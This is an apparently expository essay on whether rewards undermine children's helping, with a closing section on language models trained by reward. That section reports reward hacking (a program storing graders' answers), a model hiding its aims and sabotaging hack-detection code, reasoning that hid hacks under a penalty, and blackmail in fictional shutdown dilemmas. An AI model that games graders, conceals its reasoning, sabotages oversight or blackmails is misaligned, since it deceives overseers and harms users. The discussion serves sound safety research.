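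Coppens's results may also partly reflect gender, because seven of the nine older Mexican-heritage children were girls, compared with four of the nine European Americans. Coppens found no differences between boys and girls, but nine children are too few to rule them out, and families in many places expect more housework from girls.

The mothers' values may also have affected their answers. A mother who wants her son to be acomedido has more reason to remember the day he swept the floor unasked than a mother who thinks of toddlers as a hindrance. The interviewer did not know what the study predicted, but she and Coppens classified the answers and had met the mothers, so they knew which group each mother belonged to.

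Even if none of these factors mattered, the comparisons would not show that paying children reduces their helping. As with sticker charts, parents may start paying because a child has stopped helping. The children who worked without pay had also watched adults work, shared real tasks and grown up expecting to help. Any of these could have made them helpful even if their parents had paid them.

The comparisons do show that Maya, Mexican-heritage and Ethiopian children regularly do long, useful and often dull work, many of them without wages or prizes. Some children will therefore do chores for nothing, though parents who say their own children wouldn't may be right.

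### Training American parents

To find out whether the parents' methods cause children to help, researchers would have to teach those methods to other families. Fairchild and Duncan (2025) made a first attempt in *I now see my toddler as a helper*, using a program called Raising Helpful Toddlers. They recruited 30 American parents and caregivers of children aged one to four, mainly through childcare centers in a small Midwestern city.

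The parents attended an online session of about 90 minutes. They watched videos of toddlers helping, including one who handed her mother dishes from the dishwasher, and discussed how their own children tried to help. The trainers advised them to invite their children into the housework, let the children choose when to help, and guide clumsy attempts instead of stopping them. They also advised against rewarding particular acts of help. Each parent picked two chores and made a plan. For the next two weeks the parents kept daily logs, and Fairchild, who had developed the program, called them each week.

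Every parent reported using at least some of the advice. Half said their children were taking more initiative, and 23 of the 30 said they now talked or thought about housework more as something the family did together. In one family, a child was rolling the clothes around while one parent folded them, and the other parent was getting agitated. The parent folding the clothes asked the child to help put them in the drawers, and the child happily did so several times. The parents' average confidence also rose from 26 to 30 on a 39-point scale (*d* = 0.58, leaving out one parent with an unusually large increase).

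These results show that parents liked the program and could use it, but they are weak evidence that it made toddlers more helpful. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not observe the children or measure how much they helped beforehand. The trainers had told parents that toddlers like to help and are sometimes trying to help when they get in the way. A parent who believed this might report more helping even if the child's behavior had not changed. Parents may also have wanted to please Fairchild, who was asking them about her own program.

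The parents were also atypical. Twenty-one of the 30 had a postgraduate degree, and all but one lived in a two-parent home. But many had only one to three hours with their child on a weekday, mostly taken up by dinner and bedtime, and some saved the new approach for weekends. A single parent working a late shift would have even less time to let a two-year-old help with the dishes.

Fairchild and Duncan propose a randomized trial with observers who do not know which parents have had the training. That would test the training as a whole, but not its advice about rewards, which was a small part of it. To test that advice, researchers could teach all the parents to share real work with their toddlers and ask a random half to also give a small treat for helping.

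## Explanations of why rewards reduce helping, compared

Toddlers helped less after an adult had rewarded their help with toy cubes, and three-year-olds shared less after receiving gifts. At least six explanations could account for these results. They differ on whether the children's wish to help had changed at all, and therefore on what parents should expect once the rewards stop.

Two of the six explanations come from the research on drawing. Under the overjustification hypothesis, a child who helps for a prize concludes that she helped because of the prize. Under cognitive evaluation theory, a prize that feels like pressure makes helping seem less like the child's own choice. The other four explanations involve disappointment, trade, reputation and what children think other people expect of them.

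### Disappointment when the rewards stop

A toddler who is used to getting cubes for helping may be frustrated when they stop. Helping for nothing may also seem worse than it did before because she now compares it with helping for a cube, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Either way, she could still care about the adult as much as before, and her helping should dip and then recover as she gets used to helping without cubes.

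Perry, Bussey and Redman (1977), in *Reward-induced decreased play effects*, tested this idea with seven-year-olds. The children first drew pictures, some for a promised reward and some for nothing. Before a period of free play, the researchers told half of each group that they would get a reward at the end, whether or not they drew. The earlier reward reduced drawing during free play only among children who were not promised this later one.

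This is hard to explain with the overjustification hypothesis, which predicts that a girl who has decided she draws for prizes will not regain her interest when she hears about a prize for something else. But children who had just won a prize by drawing may have assumed that drawing would win the next one too.

*The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017) reports that adults also did less of a task immediately after payment for it ended, but soon returned to their original level or went above it. The researchers think people wanted a break after working harder for the money. That explanation doesn't fit the toddlers, because those who got no cubes had also helped five times and kept helping.

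Disappointment could explain the whole effect of the cubes, since the test phase followed immediately, but it explains the drawing results less well. Deci and colleagues found that material rewards still reduced children's interest at least a week later, by which time most children would presumably have got over a missing certificate. In Perry and colleagues' version, the effect might last longer, because they think the frustration makes the activity itself unpleasant.

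### Payment turns a favor into a trade

People usually do favors without thinking about payment. If someone offers them money, they may start comparing it with the effort, and a small payment can then seem worse than none. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested this with Israeli teenagers collecting for charity door to door.

The teenagers, about 16 years old, worked in pairs, with 30 pairs in each of three groups. An experimenter told every group how important the cause was and that the amount each pair raised would become public. One group got no pay, one got 1 percent of what it collected and one got 10 percent. An earlier version of the paper, Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough* (1998), gives the results in shekels.

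| Pay | Average raised per pair | Pairs that raised nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 238.67 | 3 of 30 |
| 1 percent | 153.67 | 9 of 30 |
| 10 percent | 219.33 | 2 of 30 |

On average, pairs offered higher pay raised more money than pairs offered low pay, but unpaid pairs raised at least as much as either group. The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The difference between no pay and 1 percent had a *p* value of .098, above the usual .05 cutoff, and much of it came from pairs who hardly tried. Among pairs who raised at least 100 shekels, the three groups did not differ reliably.

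The size of the payment may also have mattered more than being paid at all. A pair that raised 200 shekels at the lower rate earned two shekels between them, which they may have found insulting. University students showed the same pattern when they answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. On average, they got 28 right for no extra pay, 23 for a tenth of a shekel per answer, and 35 for a whole shekel per answer. Answering test questions does little to help anyone, so tiny payments may discourage many kinds of effort, not just helping.

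People do not seem to expect a small payment to reduce how much others raise. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 25 other students a share of the money one pair had raised. The students could choose an unpaid pair, or give up part of their share to choose a pair that was paid 1 percent of what it raised, and 19 chose the paid pair.

Penalties can have a similar effect. In another study by the same researchers, cited in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006), day-care centers began fining parents who picked up their children late. More parents then came late, perhaps because they saw the extra time as something they could buy.

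More recent studies of charity have also found that incentives can backfire. In Chao's field experiment, according to the abstract reprinted in National Affairs, people were less likely to donate when a nonprofit offered them a thank-you gift. Chao suggests that the gift drew attention away from their other reasons for giving. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) successfully replicated the finding in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. This gives it some support, because they could replicate only 54 percent of the studies they tried, and the effects they found were on average less than half the original size. They repeated only online experiments, however, so their result presumably does not confirm the effect of the mailing itself.

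The toy cubes and the puppet's gifts were explicit trades, so a child who had learned how the game worked might reasonably stop when the other player stopped giving anything in return. However, the teenagers in the charity experiment collected less while pay was still on offer, whereas the toddlers helped just as readily while they were getting cubes. The charity experiment had no unpaid test phase, so it cannot show whether people keep treating a favor as a trade after the payments end.

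Young children also consider who is making an offer, not just how much they would get. Behavioral Scientist's *Infans economicus* describes an experiment by Tasimi and Wynn in which children could take graham crackers from a character who was always nice or more crackers from one who was always bad. Only one in five chose the bad character when he offered twice as many, and fewer than half did when he offered eight times as many.

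### A reward makes a good act weaker evidence of good character

Suppose ten-year-old Grace collects money for a children's hospital. If nobody pays her, her neighbors will probably conclude that she cares about sick children, but if she earns a commission, they can't be as sure. A reputation for kindness is part of what she gets from collecting, and the commission weakens it, so she may collect less.

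Bénabou and Tirole, who are economists, turned this argument into a mathematical model. Each person chooses how much to contribute so as to make the following expression as large as possible:

(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + x·[γ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − γ_y·E(v_y | a, y)]

Here a is how much Grace collects, and y is her reward for each unit. v_a is how much she values contributing, and v_y is how much she values the reward. C(a) is the time and effort collecting takes her.

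The part in square brackets is about her image. E(v_a | a, y) is how much her neighbors think she cares about the cause, given what she collected and what she earned for it. E(v_y | a, y) is how much they think she cares about the reward. The weight γ_a is how much she wants to seem caring, and γ_y is how much she wants not to seem greedy. The factor x is how visible her collecting is. If nobody will know about it, x is zero and the image term disappears.

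One of Bénabou and Tirole's own examples shows how a reward can backfire. They set the average person's concern for the cause at 4 and the average value of the reward at 3. The combined weight on seeming caring, x·γ_a, is 36, and nobody minds seeming greedy. The cost of effort is a²/2. They also assume that people differ five times as much in how much they care about the cause as in how much they value the reward. The average contribution is then:

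4 + 3y + 36 / (1 + 0.04y²)

| Reward rate (y) | Concern for the cause | Wish for the reward | Wish to seem caring | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 18 | 37 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 7.2 | 41.2 |

According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), what people give without a reward shows exactly how much they care. At a reward rate of 5, a large contribution could also mean that someone likes the reward, so the image motive falls by half. The reward adds 15 to the average contribution and the weaker image motive takes away 18, for a net fall of 3. At a rate of 10, the reward is large enough to offset the loss from the weaker image motive. The result depends heavily on how much people care about their image. If the weight on image were 20 instead of 36, a reward of 5 would raise the average contribution from 24 to 29.

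The best evidence Bénabou and Tirole offer is an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Without payment, 52 percent of the women agreed, compared with 30 percent when they were offered about $7 and 53 percent when they could pass the money on to a charity. Payment did not reliably change how many men agreed. These results fit the model if women care more than men about seeming kind, which Bénabou and Tirole assume but the experiment did not measure.

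They also cite a 1973 study by Upton, in which payment brought in new blood donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free. Rewards could similarly lead reluctant children to help more and willing children to help less.

In this model, though, a reward reduces contributions only while it is on offer. Once it stops, y goes back to zero, an unrewarded act again shows how much a person cares, and the average contribution in the example returns to 40. But children's helping and sharing fell after the rewards had stopped. The model can explain this only with an extra assumption, such as that children still expect others to suspect their motives.

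Bénabou and Tirole suggest a second reading, in which the person is her own observer. People forget why they did something more easily than what they did, so Grace may later judge her own kindness by her record of good deeds. This version is close to the overjustification hypothesis. It could explain why somebody cares about rewards when nobody is watching, but it still doesn't explain why she would help less once the rewards are gone.

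### A reward or praise suggests that nobody expected the act

Parents seldom praise a ten-year-old for wearing shoes to school, because they expect it. If a father praises his son enthusiastically for clearing the table, the boy may conclude that most children don't do it and that he doesn't have to.

*Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) tested whether adults draw such conclusions. In one of its six studies, 1,146 people imagined visiting an unfamiliar country. They read that someone there had helped an elderly man with his bags, and guessed what percentage of people in that country would do the same. The average guess was 51 percent among those who read that a bystander had praised the help, 60 percent if the bystander only mentioned it, and 62 percent if the bystander said nothing.

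In another study, 580 people imagined tipping a taxi driver 15 percent in a foreign country and then overhearing a comment about it. Those who overheard praise guessed that 26 percent of people there tipped that much, while those who overheard a neutral remark guessed 51 percent. The praise group also expected to tip slightly less next time, averaging 3.5 on a scale from 1 (much less than before) to 7 (much more), compared with 4.0 for the neutral group. A similar study about a restaurant produced almost the same result.

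But Anderson and colleagues also asked 440 people about a player who had given away $4 out of $10. Those who read that an observer had praised the gift expected the player to give $4.00 in the next round, and those who read a neutral message expected $3.97. The researchers suggest that praise may be more informative when people are in a foreign country and don't know the customs.

All the participants were adults, and the studies measured what they expected to happen, not what they did. The researchers only speculate that young children, who are still learning what people expect, might draw the same conclusion from a parent's praise. But praise did not visibly reduce toddlers' helping or three-year-olds' sharing, which counts against this explanation.

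Anderson and colleagues did not test material rewards, but these could carry a similar message. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded donations only up to a set amount. People who would otherwise have given more than that amount gave 13 percent less. The researchers attribute the drop to weaker intrinsic motivation, but generous people may also have inferred from the limit how much was enough.

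A large reward can also suggest that a task is unpleasant or that the person may not be good at it. Bénabou and Tirole mention this effect from their earlier work and think it applies well to raising children. For example, a girl whose mother offers her five dollars to visit her grandmother may wonder whether the visit will be unpleasant.

### How the explanations compare

The table shows what each explanation most naturally predicts. Its supporters could often adjust it to fit a different result.

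| Explanation | Surprise reward | Praise | Situations that nobody rewarded | 20-month-olds | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overjustification | No harm | Harm if the child helps to get it | Harm if the child draws a broad conclusion | Harm unlikely | Harm lasts |
| Reward feels controlling | No harm | Harm only if it adds pressure | Harm if the child still feels pushed | Harm possible | Harm lasts |
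| Disappointment | Little harm from one | Harm if the child has come to expect it | Harm if the child still hopes for a reward | Harm likely | Harm fades |
| Favor becomes a trade | No harm | No harm | Harm with the partner who paid | Harm possible | Harm lasts with that partner |
| Act is weaker evidence of character | No harm | Benefit, unless praise looks like the motive | No harm | Harm unlikely | No harm |
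| Act seems unusual or optional | Harm | Harm | Harm for similar acts | Harm unlikely | Harm lasts until the child learns what others do |
| **Result so far** | No harm to drawing | No clear harm to helping or sharing | Less sharing of dice | Less helping | Less drawing; no good test of helping |

The surprise certificate result counts against the idea that rewards make an act seem unusual, because a surprise certificate should then have reduced drawing as much as a promised one did. However, drawing is not a duty, so this is not a fair test for helping. The other explanations are all consistent with the result.

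The dice result fits several explanations. The three-year-olds could have changed their minds about sharing or about that puppet, or they could still have been hoping for presents. A simple trade with the puppet is less likely, because children also kept the dice when the gifts had come from the experimenter.

The toddler results are the biggest problem for explanations that involve reputation. To behave as the model describes, a 20-month-old would have to realize that the adult was judging her character, and that getting a cube as a reward made her help less impressive. But being seen made no clear difference to how much 18-month-olds helped.

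Judging one's own character is also hard for a toddler. Toddlers may draw conclusions about themselves that they can't put into words, so the overjustification hypothesis could still apply to them. But the other explanations require much less understanding, since a toddler only has to be disappointed at not getting a cube, feel pushed, or learn that this adult gives cubes in return for pens.

Rewards most plausibly reduce helping for different reasons at different ages. Disappointment or a simple sense that help is traded for rewards is enough to explain the toddlers' behavior. Schoolchildren can also think about why they help and how they look to others, so concern for reputation might explain some of the effect at age eight but not at 20 months. None of the child experiments tested this directly.

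### An experiment that could separate them

The most useful experiment would compare three groups of children. One group would earn a toy for each act of help. A second would get just as many toys at similar intervals, whether or not they helped. A third would get none. The researchers would then stop giving out toys and test half of each group straight away and the other half a week later. Every child would have chances to help both the adult who had given out the toys and a stranger.

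If disappointment is the cause, both groups that got toys should help less at first but recover within a week. If the children have learned to trade help for toys, only those who earned toys should help less, and mainly when the familiar adult needs something. If earning toys has weakened children's own reasons for helping, they should also help the stranger less, and still do so after a week.

That last result would fit both the overjustification hypothesis and cognitive evaluation theory. To tell them apart, the researchers could offer the earned toys in a relaxed way to some children and in a pressuring way to others. The toy is an equally obvious reason for helping in both cases, so only cognitive evaluation theory clearly predicts that pressure will reduce helping further. Repeating the experiment with eight-year-olds, some of whom could help without anyone finding out, would show whether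 reputation matters more as children get older.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the true effect is 0.43 standard deviations, the average effect for children rewarded for taking part in an activity. To have a good chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 90 children in each of the three groups at each of the two test times. That makes about 540 children, 15 times as many as in the experiment with the toy cubes.

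## AI models trained by reward

AI companies use rewards to make language models more helpful. Some people who follow AI have suggested on online forums that this could backfire as it does in humans, with an interest in the reward replacing whatever else made a model helpful. They call this the overjustification effect, the term psychologists used to explain why preschoolers lost interest in drawing. The comparison is weak because "reward" mostly means something different for language models than it does for humans.

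### How a reward changes a language model

A language model is a program that writes text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how likely it is to write each word. Developers first adjust the parameters until the model predicts existing text well, and then usually train it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which typically comes next, the model writes its own answers and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward. The grader may be a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, or an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly.

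The simplest method, called the policy gradient, changes the parameters after each answer by this amount:

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(answer | request)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, R is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward for similar answers. π(answer | request) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that request. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to make the answer more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

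Suppose a user wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the model is equally likely to write a clear letter or a confusing one. For simplicity, a single parameter θ controls the choice, with the probability of a clear letter equal to 1 / (1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0. The grader gives a clear letter 1 and a confusing one 0, so the baseline is 0.5. If the model writes a clear letter, the reward is 0.5 above the baseline and the gradient is also 0.5. With α set to 1, θ rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which raises the probability of a clear letter from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

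Training by reward works even if the model is never told about the reward. The toddlers saw the toy cube before they picked up the pen, but the model's reward, R, is assigned after it answers and is used only in the training calculation.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people are usually wrong to treat reward as the model's goal. Suppose developers reward an AI agent for putting trash away. In Turner's account, the reward strengthens whatever parts of the program led the agent to recognize trash, go to it and put it away. It doesn't teach the agent how good it is to have a tidy room. The agent could become very good at putting trash away without aiming at reward.

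Turner goes further and claims that agents trained in this way will not come to value reward above other things. A contributor to *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that this is not true even of policy-gradient training, because a model can develop its own learning procedure, which may pursue reward. The objection seems fair but limited. Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but doesn't rule out the possibility.

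In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx raises a similar puzzle about people. Theories of learning use "reward" both for a signal that changes later behavior and for something a person tries to achieve. A sticker can be both, since a child may want it and may act differently after getting it. In the policy-gradient rule, reward is only the signal. The overjustification hypothesis therefore does not apply to a model unless the model can detect that its behavior may be rewarded.

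### Two reasons for the same good answer

Ben sorts 15 cards because he feels sorry for the sick boy, and Dan sorts 15 because he wants to live up to being called a helper. The number of cards doesn't show why each boy helped. A grader that sees only a language model's output has the same difficulty, because different dispositions can produce the same output.

Suppose a user asks for a program that calculates what each guest owes after a shared dinner, and the grader tests it on three sample dinners. One model writes a working program because the user needs one, and another because it will get a good grade. Whether or not the models have feelings, the first model's answer would change if the user's needs changed, and the second's would change if the grading changed. As long as a correct program is the easiest way to pass, both models write one and get a reward of 1, so the score can't be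 used to tell them apart.

When the grading has a flaw, a model can earn reward without doing the task. Suppose a correct program is hard to write, and an honest attempt passes seven times in ten. A program that stores the right answers for the three sample dinners used in grading passes every time, although it is useless for any other dinner.

| | Average reward | Average reward minus a baseline of 0.85 | Effect of training |
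|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt at a correct program | 0.7 | −0.15 | Less likely |
| Stored answers to the three samples | 1.0 | +0.15 | More likely |

Researchers call the second approach reward hacking. The numbers are invented, but they show how a reward can favor one reason for acting over another without anyone intending it.

The forum essay *we need to rl less* hypothesizes that recent models cheat because developers have rewarded them so heavily for programming and other skills that the models' varied values have given way to an obsession with whatever the grader will reward. This resembles the idea that rewards undermine children's other motives, but the proposed mechanism is different. A child who concludes that she draws for certificates has reinterpreted her own behavior, whereas a model that cheats by storing the answers may do so because training made that behavior more likely.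 Testing the hypothesis would require comparing these models with similar ones that received less reward training.

### When cheating earns the reward

Several experiments have examined what else changes when a model learns to cheat for reward. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to fool automatic graders, then trained it by reward on real coding tasks whose graders could be fooled in those ways.

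The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In about half of its replies to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to look harmless while hiding other aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. After standard safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent. Similarly, a classroom game in Sweden improved pupils' behavior during lessons but not in the hallways.

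The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks where it could, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. Since cheating earned the same reward with or without permission, the reward alone cannot explain why the misconduct spread. The researchers think the model has learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and that permission breaks this association.

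This somewhat resembles the experiment with Doggie, in which giving away a sticker made children more generous only when it was a freely chosen sacrifice. In both studies, an act seems to have affected other behavior only when the circumstances made it look like a sign of character. The resemblance doesn't show that the model judges its own character, because an association between kinds of text would be enough to explain the result. The experiment with the model was also about misconduct appearing, not about good behavior fading as it does in undermining, so it is better evidence that the meaning of a rewarded act matters than that rewards weaken a motive to help.

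A reward can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning.

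| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26 percent rise is in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from only two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

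Five-year-olds also change what they show others, for instance by claiming to have given away more stickers than they did, but they probably know that someone is judging them. Penalizing a model for using certain words makes it less likely to use them, whether or not it has any idea of being watched.

### Teaching a model reasons instead of only good behavior

Chinese preschoolers shared more after hearing a reason from their mother than after an order. Claude's developers made a loosely similar comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), where they tested ways to stop the model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down finds evidence of an engineer's affair and could use it for blackmail. In others, it could sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime.

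The researchers first generated thousands of similar temptations and trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on transcripts in which the model resisted them. They then generated new transcripts in which it also discussed its ethical reasons for resisting. In a third approach, a user faced the temptation instead of the model, and the model gave advice. The table shows the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average rate of misconduct in the three dilemmas.

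| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The transcripts in the second row all showed the right behavior but helped relatively little. The advice worked as well as the largest set of examples, though it used about a twenty-eighth as much text and looked much less like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to the test can lower the score on that test without making the model behave better elsewhere.

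The content of the advice mattered more than its topic. Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training. So the benefit came from good answers, which included good reasons, though the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways too.

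The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one comparison, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. They wondered whether a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, much as a child can repeat a rule without having internalized it. Models that remembered the documents better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Even the later Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so the character Anthropic describes is not quite the same as the one the model reports as its own.

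These results do not show that reasons work better than rewards, because most of the experiments trained the model to imitate written examples and used no rewards. The researchers report similar effects when they used the same kinds of requests in reinforcement learning, but they do not claim their methods would stop a model from hacking a flawed reward.

The Anthropic group that studies what happens inside the company's models thinks alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The group also thinks attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over much better than other training. Praising children's character has similarly uneven effects.

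### Promising a model money

A reward promised in a request is closer to a sticker promised to a child than the reward in reinforcement learning is, because the model can read the promise before acting. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested such promises on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. They wrote 1,305 tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion, and added short messages before them. The messages included a promise of $1,000 for success, threats of a loss or a punishment, encouragement, and statements that there was no point in trying.

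The models rated their motivation for each task on a scale up to 100. In separate sessions, they either chose between two tasks or completed one. Another language model judged the quality of the completed work and the effort it showed.

The promise of money raised the models' ratings of their motivation and made them choose the paid task more often, but its effect on their work varied between models. The threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise in four of the five models. Telling the models that a task was meaningless had the most consistent effect, and made every model's answers shorter and worse.

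Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation, but make no claim about inner experience. Higher ratings went with better work (*r* = .33), but that could partly reflect task difficulty. A model may give a low rating to counting to a billion because it cannot do it, and then perform poorly for the same reason, not because it lacks motivation. The experiments with added messages avoid this problem because the researchers put the same message before both easy and hard tasks.

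The models' ratings also resembled what people expect of one another. For 60 of the tasks, 162 adults guessed how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be. The models' ratings correlated .47 with the guesses about people and .39 with the guesses about AI. For example, the adults expected people, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, and the models reported high motivation to do it. Nahum and colleagues suggest that models may learn such patterns from what people write about human behavior.

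If so, a model could show an undermining effect by imitation. Its training text presumably includes many stories of people who lost interest in a hobby once they were paid for it, and a model that has just lost a promised $1,000 might write as if it had lost interest too. The user who had offered the money would then get worse help, whether or not the model felt anything. Nahum and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether this happens, because they ran the offers in separate sessions and never withdrew one to see what the model did next.

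### Where the comparison with children breaks down

The drawing and toddler experiments tested only children who already liked to draw or who helped readily. A model that has only learned to predict text has no comparable habit of helping users. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. Reward training is part of what makes it helpful, so at this stage there is little for a reward to undermine. Once a model is helpful, though, further rewards, such as those for passing coding tests, could weaken its tendency to help.

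Another difference is whether the reward is expected. Preschoolers lost interest in drawing only when they had been promised a certificate, and developers do not usually promise a model anything. But a model trained on thousands of graded tasks may learn to recognize signs of a grader. It might then act differently when those signs are missing, which could look like undermining.

Cognitive evaluation theory is the hardest explanation to apply to language models, because researchers know of nothing in a model that corresponds to feeling controlled. A model can write that it feels pressured, but such reports are based on human descriptions of pressure and may not describe anything in the model. The theory therefore doesn't clearly predict how a reward would affect a model.

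The term "overjustification" can mislead because research on children and research on AI use it differently. *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) discusses it as a problem in training from human feedback, where it refers to a model that puts too much effort into showing people that it has done well, because they score only what they can see. This is more like a child who makes sure her teacher notices her sharing than one who stops drawing when she no longer gets certificates for it.

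### How to test a model for undermining

A proper test would use the same design as the experiments with children, including a test phase without rewards. Suppose users ask a model only to translate documents, and in 40 percent of them it also warns the user about a serious mistake. Researchers could reward some identical copies of the model for these warnings. Other copies would get the same amount of training on the same documents, but their rewards would depend only on the translation. All the copies would then translate new documents with nothing to suggest that anyone was grading them.

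Copies of a model are identical, so the groups would start out exactly the same, which groups of children never do. But training involves chance, so the researchers would have to repeat it several times for each group. Collecting more answers from a single trained copy would not replace those repetitions, because it would be like observing one child many times.

Under the policy-gradient rule, the rewarded copies should give more warnings and keep doing so in the test phase. Developers normally keep a model's parameters fixed after training, so its behavior does not drift back to the old level as a child's might. Undermining would therefore be surprising in a model.

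To test the effect of expecting a reward, the researchers could tell half of the rewarded copies, in each training request, that warnings would earn a high score. The next table gives three invented results for these copies in the test phase, when requests no longer include that message. The comparison copies still give warnings 40 percent of the time.

| Warnings in the test phase | Most natural interpretation |
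|---|---|
| 90% | The habit has spread to ungraded work |
| 40% | The model learned to give extra warnings only when it sees the message |
| 15% | The reward has undermined the original tendency |

Only the last result would match the toy cube result. Even then, the model might have learned to treat a missing message as a sign that users don't want warnings. The researchers could check this by testing the copies on related behavior that the message never mentioned, such as telling a user that they are about to send a document to the wrong person.

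Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. Kutasov and colleagues came fairly close when they trained models on the constitution and then used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behavior. The models did not lose what they had learned from the documents, and their behavior in the fictional dilemmas kept improving. This is some evidence against undermining, at least when the reward favors the same conduct as the earlier training. But the researchers did not vary whether the models could expect a reward and were not testing whether rewards weaken an existing motive.

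A proposal by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, depends on the answer. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests giving a model a fairly harmless wish to score well, so that if flawed rewards teach it to cheat, it cheats for that reason and not a worse one. Developers would satisfy the wish once the model was in use, giving it less reason to cheat. Its good behavior would then depend on whatever other motives it had left. Redwood Research considers it an important uncertainty whether the wish to score well would have displaced all of them during training.
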